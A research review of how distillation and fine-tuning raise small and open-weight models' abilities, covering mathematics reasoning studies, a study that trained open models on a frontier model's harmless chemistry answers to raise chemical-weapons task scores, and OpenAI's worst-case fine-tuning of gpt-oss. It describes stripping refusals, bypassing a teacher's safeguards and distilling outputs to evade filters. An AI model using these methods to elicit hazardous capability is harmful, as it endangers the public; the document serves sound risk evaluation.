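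A rough calculation also gives an upper limit on how much a thousand examples can teach. The s1 set contains 4.7 million tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits of information, so the whole set can carry at most 80 million bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 64 billion bits in a 32-billion-parameter model. The s1 set could therefore fill little more than 0.1% of that capacity. It is far too small to contain the mathematics the student used, though it could easily contain a new habit of working. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. The same calculation gives them a limit of about 73 billion bits, which is more than the model's estimated capacity, so it does not rule out their having taught the student new mathematics.

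Experiments on those larger sets do suggest teaching. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separated how often a model is right on one try from the range of problems it can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable should raise the single-try score and leave the 256-try score about the same.

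Kim and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and kept only training problems that it had solved at least once in 256 tries. They then trained it on a larger model's solutions to those problems. Its single-try score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but given enough tries it solved no more problems than before. The trained model also never solved seven of 18 problems that the original model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries.

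DeepSeek's smallest student, which began as the same Qwen model, did learn to solve a wider range of problems. It solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 tries, against 56.7% for the original model, which did no better with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. The comparison does not establish this, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and more than 25 times as many examples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar widening in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student but attributed it to new reasoning patterns.

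In a different kind of test, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models without retraining them. They identified common steps in reasoning traces, such as checking a result, and for each found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that made it take that kind of step. The trained reasoning model determined when to apply an adjustment, and the base model wrote the text. If training had mostly taught the model when to use steps it could already perform, this hybrid should score nearly as well as the reasoning model.

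Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four of DeepSeek's distilled students. At 32 billion parameters, on a test of school mathematics, the reinforcement-learning hybrid rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. The distillation hybrid rose from 69.4% to 78.4%, while the distilled student itself scored 97.6%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation gives students new ways of reasoning, but accept that the low recovery might instead reflect a weakness in how they found the adjustments. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest distilled students and 15% to 20% for the two largest, which suggests that bigger base models can already do more of what the teacher's examples demonstrate.

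The findings are compatible because these distilled students all learned from more than a thousand examples. A small set can change how a model works and let it use what it knows, while a very large one can probably add abilities as well. In both cases the choice of base model matters, and a base model's score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of what someone could get from it with $20 of training.

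Some of what fine-tuning draws out may be memory of the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen models only the beginning of each MATH-500 question. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family still answered 46% of them correctly when given the first 60% of the text, a strong sign that the questions were in its training data. The MATH-500 results are therefore weak evidence for either explanation, but memorization cannot account for s1.1's 50% on the 2025 AIME.

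### Smaller students and longer tasks

The s1 and LIMO results come from a student near the middle of the size range for small models, and the recipe works less well on smaller ones. *A Sober Look* tested a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which scored 18% or 22% on AIME 2024, depending on the testing software. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 52%, but it had a far larger training set and started from a model specialised in mathematics.

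In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked for the student sizes at which a strong teacher stops being the best one. They trained ten students, from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared a reasoning model's long traces with an ordinary model's short ones and, separately, an ordinary teacher with 72 billion parameters with one with 3 billion. The table shows the Qwen students' average percentage scores on five mathematics tests.

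| Student (billions of parameters) | Long traces | Short traces | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Every student up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, including two from the Llama family, although the difference for the 3-billion-parameter Llama was only 0.6 points. The smaller, weaker teacher was better only for students up to 1.5 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the larger teacher was slightly ahead in both families. The paper's summary nevertheless gives 3 billion as the limit for both effects.

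Li and colleagues suspect that the smallest students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a strong teacher. In support, they found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. Training on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student to 45.9%, above its result with either kind alone.

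Model size doesn't seem to fix these limits. DeepSeek's smallest student learned a good deal from R1's long traces, but it started from a model already trained on mathematics and used a hundred times as many samples as Li and colleagues did. Alibaba's later Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than the students that did poorly, scored 85.7% on AIME 2025. Treating 3 billion parameters as a safe threshold would be unwise.

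Reliability over long tasks is a weakness even at 32 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues split a hard geometry problem into four steps and gave each model eight tries at each one. The s1.1 model succeeded every time on the first two steps, seven times on the third and three times on the fourth. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is the product of these success rates, about 33%. It solved the whole problem in three of eight tries. A model with a 95% chance of success at each of twenty independent steps would complete them all only about 36% of the time.

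Repeated attempts can make up for some of this in mathematics. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on small datasets could solve about as many AIME problems as R1 when given several attempts. That helps a user who can recognise a right answer and make many attempts, which laboratory work often does not allow.

### Why facts transfer less well than procedures

Researchers were once much more sceptical about distilling text from closed models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models trained to imitate systems such as ChatGPT. The students picked up the teacher's style and became better at following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Human raters had difficulty noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a powerful base model gave a company a competitive advantage that imitation could not easily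 remove.

The results from 2025 overturned part of this. Students of reasoning models made large gains in mathematics and programming, where imitation had seemed weak. Copying style was more useful when the style included working through a problem. Li and colleagues found that the tokens made more likely by training on long traces were mostly expressions such as "wait" and "but", which often come just before the model checks or abandons a step. Base models had also improved. Qwen1.5, an older base model, reached only 10% on AIME even with good traces, so the 2023 paper was right to stress the base model.

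Its finding about facts has held up better. A student can learn a procedure, such as checking an answer by substituting it back into the equation, from a small sample of its teacher's text. The procedure is short and applies to thousands of problems, and every trace that uses it reinforces it. A fact may appear in one example or none, and learning it doesn't help the student learn others, so the student has to see each fact separately, usually many times.

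A model's size also limits how many facts it can store. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews later work, including an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a calculation that implies much lower capacity, in which memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The estimates differ on how much a small model can hold, but the review finds that capacity for facts grows in proportion to size. A 7-billion-parameter student therefore has about a hundredth of the capacity of a 700-billion-parameter teacher, however well it reasons.

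Thinking for longer doesn't recover a fact that the model never stored. An early sign of this was that OpenAI's o1-mini, though skilled at mathematics, did far worse than GPT-4o on short factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied the length of thinking in 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's students and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. It found that more thinking was not yet an effective way to improve results on tasks that depend on knowledge.

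The science results in *LIMO* are probably consistent with this. Training on mathematics alone raised the student's GPQA score from 48.0% to 66.7%, but 817 mathematics problems can't have taught it much biology or chemistry. More likely, the student became better at using science it already knew and at eliminating wrong options. What the student learned in pretraining limits that kind of gain. OpenAI has remarked that many harmful abilities rest on knowledge, so the limit could matter more for those abilities than for mathematics.

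### How far tools can fill the gap

A student model that can look facts up doesn't have to store them. Tools have already helped small models with other weaknesses. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models trained only on traces scored no higher than 65% on hard AIME problems. A model that could run Python code passed that limit because it no longer had to do long calculations in text.

Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, gave three models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters a text editor for repairing faulty programs. The models issued one short editing command at a time, and the editor kept track of the program, ran it after each change and returned any error message. The team made about 35,000 demonstrations without a teacher model, by damaging correct programs and recording how to undo the damage. The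 models trained first on these demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Models of up to 3 billion parameters repaired programs better with the editor than when they answered directly, while training them to reason in text brought no such improvement.

Search offers less help than this. It can supply published facts, which should help most when a student reasons well but lacks knowledge. But search results don't show whether a plan works. The student still needs enough background to choose the right query, judge sources and detect when a published account leaves out a step. Those judgements draw on the same broad knowledge that small models have least room for. Some practical knowledge was also never written down, because people learn it by doing the work. Search probably narrows the gap most for questions with a single documented answer, and least for long practical tasks in which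 the user doesn't know what is missing.

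## Open models fine-tuned on a frontier model's harmless chemistry answers

DeepSeek's students, s1 and LIMO all made large gains in mathematics, but getting better at mathematics does not necessarily make a model more useful to someone planning serious harm. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then measured whether the models had become better at chemical-weapons tasks. The team came from MATS, a research training programme, and the companies Anthropic and Scale AI.

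The experiment is mainly relevant to the claim that safeguards on a frontier model are enough to keep others from acquiring its hazardous capabilities. If training on harmless answers can raise a student model's hazardous capability, the student can acquire some of that capability even when a company's filters make no mistakes.

### Tasks, students and training sets

The eight tasks came from earlier work on a filter against chemical-weapons misuse. Each requires a written procedure, on topics ranging from making and purifying a substance to increasing production and handling it safely.

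The student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The team started from versions whose refusals other people had already removed, so the experiment measured capability rather than willingness to answer. Removing refusals can damage a model, but the chemistry training seems to have done more than repair such damage. On 20 harmless but difficult chemistry questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 on an eight-point scale with its refusals, 0.81 once they were removed, and 1.41 after the chemistry training.

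In most experiments, the teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It answered about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, after the team had screened out subjects likely to be linked to weapons. For comparison, the team also trained students on two other datasets of broadly similar size, one of chemistry textbooks and one of answers the student model had written itself.

### How to calculate the gap recovered

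The main result is a percentage called the performance gap recovered. Write W for the student's score before training, F for its score after fine-tuning, and S for the score of a stronger reference model:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}$$

In a hypothetical example, a student scores 1.0 before training and 1.8 after, and the reference model scores 3.0. The student has gained 0.8 of the 2.0 points that separated it from the reference model, so it has recovered 40% of the gap. A student whose score didn't change would recover 0%, and one whose score fell would have a negative percentage.

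*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the measure to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. They defined S as the student's score after training on correct answers, which is a natural ceiling. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which a student can exceed, so the figure can be higher than 100%. If the student in the example scored 4.6 after training, it would have recovered 180%.

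The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. A student that rose from 2.9 to match a reference score of 3.0 would have recovered 100% of the gap by improving a tenth of a point. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the figure is invalid when the untrained student already beats the reference model. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore averaged only tasks on which Claude beat the untrained student by more than four standard errors. This makes the averages more stable, but it excludes tasks on which the open model was already about as good as Claude.

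### What the students gained

The table shows the average gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B. S is always Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, even when a newer model generated the training answers.

| Training set | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Textbook text | −4.6 |
| Textbook text, rewritten as questions and answers | −1.7 |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8 |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 47.2 |
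| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1 |
| Matched pair: harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7 |
| Matched pair: harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9 |

All four student models improved after fine-tuning on Claude's answers. Llama 3.3 70B closed the largest share of its performance gap and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest, at 24.7%. Each model's gap depends on its own starting score, and a weaker model usually has a wider one, so the same gain in points gives it a lower percentage. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore have gained as many points as Llama 3.3 70B.

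The comparison sets suggest that the quality of the teacher's answers mattered most. A student trained on its own answers got practice at writing procedures but saw no better chemistry, and it gained little or nothing. Training on textbooks made Llama 3.3 70B slightly worse, and rewriting them as questions and answers made no significant difference. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be the only source of this kind of gain. The evidence for that is weaker, because their textbooks covered only school and undergraduate chemistry, a small part of what is publicly available.

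The team put some of Claude's answers in Llama's prompt as examples, without training the model on them. This recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and 50 examples helped no more than three. If Llama had needed only a reminder of what a good procedure looks like, a few examples should have closed most of the gap. This suggests that training taught the model something and didn't just draw out what it already knew, although the settings differed a little from those of the main experiment.

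A check on specific facts had mixed results. On four tasks, the team counted how often the student's answers contained a correct sequence of reactions, using 40 answers per task before training and 40 after. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. The student therefore learned some facts outside the harmless subject matter of its training set and forgot others.

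The tasks with the lowest recovery were also mostly about making a substance, and these probably depend more on such facts. This fits the wider pattern that small models learn procedures more easily than facts. When the team supplied the correct sequence, the trained student generally used it at least as well as the untrained one did, so a source of facts could make up for part of the weakness.

Scores on some tasks were still rising at 10,000 training examples, while scores on others levelled off at about 500. These results are less certain than those of the team's other experiments because this was the only one in which the team did not control the length of the answers, and longer answers tend to score higher.

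### The same student with a better teacher

The same Llama 3.3 70B model recovered 38.8% of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its teacher and 71.1% with Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic released less than a year later. Each successive OpenAI model was also a better teacher. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues wrote in slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference that these gains required no innovation by the adversary.

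An open-weight model can become more dangerous after release even if the published weights and training methods stay the same. A safety test at release measures what the model can learn from the frontier models available at the time. Fine-tuning the same weights on answers from a later, stronger frontier model can raise the score.

Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that if a frontier model far exceeds some dangerous threshold, an open model that learns from it might cross the threshold too. That would contradict the prediction that small models will stay below it.

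The 71.1% figure measures the student's progress toward Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not toward its new teacher. Suppose again that the untrained student scores 1.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3.0. If the newer teacher raises the student to 2.4, the student has recovered 70% of the gap to the older Claude. But if the newer teacher scores 5.0, the student has covered only 35% of the distance to that model. The paper describes the Opus-trained student as nearly matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sometimes exceeding it. The student did recover about 180% of the gap on one task, but an average of 71.1% is some way short of a match.

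The gains may not continue indefinitely. A 70-billion-parameter model can store a limited number of facts, and at some point a better teacher may write answers that the smaller model cannot learn much from. The teachers in this experiment had not reached that point.

### Harmful data and distance from the target

To estimate how much a filter helps, Kaunismaa and colleagues built two training sets in nearly the same way. One contained harmless chemistry, and the other contained answers about chemical weapons, excluding any that mentioned the substances in the eight test tasks. Training on the harmful set recovered 50.9% of the gap, and training on the harmless set recovered 33.7%. Keeping harmful answers from the student therefore reduced the gain by about a third.

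The team created the harmful set by bypassing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals. If this made Claude's answers worse, the comparison understates the value of safeguards. The team could not check this on weapons tasks because it had no version of the model without safety training. On harmless questions, the same procedure slightly raised Claude's scores.

The teacher's quality mattered more than whether its answers were harmful. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1%, while harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9%. The team composed the questions differently in these two experiments, so the comparison is not exact, but for harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet the two methods differed by only about five points (38.8% and 33.7%). Existing safeguards did not prevent the gain, even in a filtered system that had largely withstood thousands of hours of attempted misuse.

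The subject of the training answers also made a large difference. Fine-tuning on the kind of chemistry closest to the test tasks recovered 33.7%, and a closely related kind recovered 28.6%. Two more distant branches of chemistry recovered only 11.2% and 7.4%. A field outside chemistry recovered 16.9%, but this figure is inflated because one of the eight tasks belongs mainly to that field. Some tasks also require general skills that many sciences teach, such as working safely or checking a product's purity.

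This steep fall is good evidence that the student learned more than Claude's style. Claude's answers in the distant fields had a similar length and layout, so a student that learned only style should have gained about as much from them. The fall is also somewhat encouraging for companies, which might need to restrict only a narrow part of chemistry, though that part includes much ordinary and useful work.

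### How well the scores measure useful answers

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. No chemist carried out any of the procedures. Gemini judged three or four parts of the task separately for technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense in order. On the scale from 0 to 8, a score of 4 means an answer is as good as the references.

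The team also used an older method that counts technical keywords. By that measure Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap, but there are strong reasons to ignore this figure. Published harmless procedures that experts had vetted contained only about 40% of the keywords, the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The comparison with reference answers produced a more sensible ranking, scoring the published procedures 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8.

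As a further check, human experts compared 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks. The judge model preferred the same answer as the experts 88% of the time, though always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time. The judge and the experts agreed less closely on how much better an answer was, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. The 88% comes from direct comparisons between two answers, whereas the main results compare each answer with the references, a step the experts did not test in the same way.

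The judge missed many errors. When the team planted mistakes in good answers, the judge caught and lowered the score for 50.9% of them, while keyword counting caught 10.5%. (The recovery from harmful data is also 50.9%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The judge caught 72.6% of the most obvious mistakes, such as a wildly wrong temperature.

The main danger is that training replaced obvious mistakes with subtle ones that the judge misses, so that the student's score rose although its procedure would still fail. Missed mistakes would not by themselves create a false gain if the judge missed them equally often before and after training. An average score over several parts of a task is also a poor guide to success when one wrong step can ruin the whole procedure.

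Answer length is a smaller concern because the team steered all models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded those that were much longer or shorter. The paper estimates that doubling the length of Llama's answers on one task could otherwise have produced an apparent recovery of 44% with no other improvement. The same estimate implies that the gap between Llama and Claude on that task was only about 1.3 points out of 8. If so, a recovery of 38.8% would amount to about half a point.

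The judge may also have favoured students that had learned to sound like Claude, since some reference answers came from Claude. The weak results from distant fields count against this, as do the high scores for published procedures that no model wrote. The evidence that the students' written answers improved is fairly strong, but the exact percentages are much less certain and do not measure how often anyone could use the answers successfully.

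All four students date from 2024, and later small models are much more capable. A newer student would probably start with a higher score. That would leave a smaller gap between it and an old reference model, but training might still bring its score closer to the danger line. The experiment does not show which newer students would gain most, or whether the method would work in other hazardous fields. In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues ask whether it would work in biology, which they suspect depends more on knowledge.

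### From written answers to laboratory work

A laboratory trial in biology shows how far written tests and practical results can differ. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

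Those numbers are too small to rule out a useful effect. A larger share of the AI group succeeded on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

On written tests, by contrast, novices with access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Participants in the laboratory trial had to choose materials, handle equipment and notice when something had gone wrong, and a good written answer covers only part of that. They also had help from models that were probably stronger than the Llama students. A comparable test in chemistry might turn out differently, but it would be unwise to read a 38.8%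 recovery in written scores as a similar increase in practical ability.

Hands-on skill may become less important. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) warn that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They pay particular attention to AI combined with automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for skills learned only through practice. These systems are currently most common in advanced research, but the advisers expect them to spread.

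### Vetting users, removing knowledge and testing before release

Kaunismaa and colleagues reviewed safety policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The policies concentrate on attacks against each company's own models, and none explicitly covers someone who collects harmless answers and uses them to train a different model. The researchers propose that frontier companies vet users before giving them full access to scientific help, a policy known as "know your customer". They also propose that developers of open models test before release how much capability their models can gain. They admit that neither measure is perfect.

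Vetting would let companies restrict a sensitive field without closing it to everyone. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, supports a similar arrangement in which accredited researchers keep access to abilities the public does not get. Blocking the relevant chemistry is less attractive because one filtered system refused 99.92% of the team's harmless chemistry questions, which few chemists would tolerate.

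However, companies that vet users still have to tell distillers from ordinary customers, and according to the ICLR slides, only about a thousand examples are needed for a significant gain. Vetting also doesn't cover teacher models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 3.9 on the harmless research questions, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.6. The paper does not report training a student on R1's answers, but a closed model was clearly not the only source of good chemistry answers.

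Another idea in the slides is to remove hazardous knowledge from open models or plant false facts in them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), removal methods have tended to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and very little further training has been enough to undo leading ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that current methods offer no reliable assurance once people can modify a model freely.

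Leaving dangerous text out of the original training data is more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful selection of training data as one of the best current ways to make open models resist harmful modification. Such filtering may help less here, because a developer that removes dangerous text will normally keep the harmless chemistry that a student model can build on.

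The same document says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider what malicious fine-tuning could do to it. The developer can then decide against release, but the assessment's result depends on which teacher model the developer uses. A test of Llama 3.3 70B would have found a recovery of about 39% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher and about 71% with Claude 4 Opus. Developers can allow a margin for future teachers, but they have to guess its size, and they cannot withdraw the weights if they guess too low.

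## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as it could make it in biology and computer security, to estimate what a well-funded misuser could get out of the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

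Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how it will behave once someone retrains it. On long written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero before fine-tuning because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

### A large model on one graphics card

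With 116.8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is not a small model, but generating a token takes roughly as much computation as it would with an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model. Each layer contains 128 separate blocks of parameters, and the model uses only four of them for any one token, so about 5.1 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active at a time.

The computer must still hold all the parameters in memory. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each, so gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and can run in 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only the larger model. The smaller one would probably have scored lower, since it does worse on most general tests.

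### The imagined misuser and the reference model

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. Such an attacker could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch. The budget is generous compared with OpenAI's original training run, which took 2.1 million GPU-hours and would cost about $6 million at $3 per hour.

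OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models. One round of training cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering scores on general science questions. OpenAI also trained the model on specialist tasks and web browsing for biology, and on puzzles from hacking contests for computer security.

The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would be too. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a newer system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

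### Results in biology

The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The other open models were DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Human experts (%) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20 | above | below | about level |
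| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63 (80th percentile); 80 (experts' most common answer) | between the two | about level | level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42 (median); 54 (upper benchmark) | below both | below | slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4 (80th percentile) | below | below | clearly above |

Wallace and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model one point higher than o3 on practical know-how, while the model card, which used the final release version, reports a higher score for o3. A one-point difference in either direction means little on tests with margins of error of several points.

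The two tests of laboratory procedures were the hardest for every model. For the unpublished set, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed them enough that no one could look them up, and added realistic mistakes. Twelve people with doctorates took the test to provide human scores for comparison. No model in the comparison, including o3, scored as high as the 80th-percentile expert.

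SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests covering virology, work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. On average the fine-tuned model, which runs on a single GPU, scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a web browser. SecureBio nevertheless found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

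Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the team built extra training data for that task, but the model still fell short of experts. Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, which had helped DeepSeek's students in mathematics, but it brought no improvement in biology. This is likely because a model that lacks a fact tends to make the same mistake on every try.

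### Results in computer security

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 contest puzzles that were rated school level, university level or had no assigned level. It kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

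In a harder test, models had to carry out a whole operation from start to finish on each of five simulated computer networks. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all five.

Removing refusals and browsing had helped most in biology, but neither was useful here. The original model never refused these tasks. Browsing advanced the work in only 4% of cases, and in 74% the model did not try browsing. Most failures came from general problems, such as using time poorly, mishandling tools and giving up too early on a promising approach.

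The team also tried distillation, training gpt-oss on successful puzzle solutions from an internal predecessor of o3. This did not improve performance, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. Distilling from a strong model therefore does not guarantee improvement, particularly when the student model has already been trained extensively in similar skills.

More attempts would help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k tries as

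$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a single try, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat mistakes. When α is 1, the tries are independent, and a lower value makes each extra try count for less. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

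### Added risk and absolute risk

OpenAI gave two main reasons for judging the release acceptable. First, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well, so the release would give little new help to someone seeking to misuse it. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

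Comparing a model with what is already available measures its marginal risk, the danger it adds. Its absolute risk is the danger it poses regardless of what else exists. Over a series of releases, absolute risk can become high even if each model adds little. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and that the best open model scores 50. Developers then release seven models, each scoring 3 points higher than the one before, so the seventh passes the threshold with a score of 71. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, and with a margin of error of 4 points, no model would be measurably better than its predecessor. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual progress and advise developers to consider both kinds of risk.

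Added risk also depends on what competitors release. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528, which the fine-tuned model generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. This made the added risk look smaller, although gpt-oss was no less capable. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

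Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what a misuser could already do with them and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss adds. But they also compared only test scores and ignored how easy each model is to run or retrain, which can make the added risk look too small. DeepSeek's R1 needs far more memory than one 80-gigabyte card provides. A model with similar abilities that fits on one card is available to many more people, which adds to the risk even if the model does not raise the best open score.

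OpenAI has not published a fixed threshold for judging absolute risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was mostly below o3, but they cannot tell how far either model was from High.

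METR made 17 recommendations in its review, and OpenAI adopted nine. These included using training data that more closely resembled the test of published laboratory procedures, and correcting that test, which had overestimated performance. OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or what might happen if someone with more resources, such as a biology company, retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

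### What the test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The security puzzles, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also used basic tools, and other researchers had obtained better results from systems that divide a task among several AI agents. These weaknesses would make the study underestimate what someone misusing the model could achieve.

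Most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of harmful ones. A model that finds errors in ordinary laboratory procedures probably has some of the skills that dangerous work requires, but its score does not show whether a novice could complete that work with the model's help. A novice might also find a way around a step that the model handles poorly.

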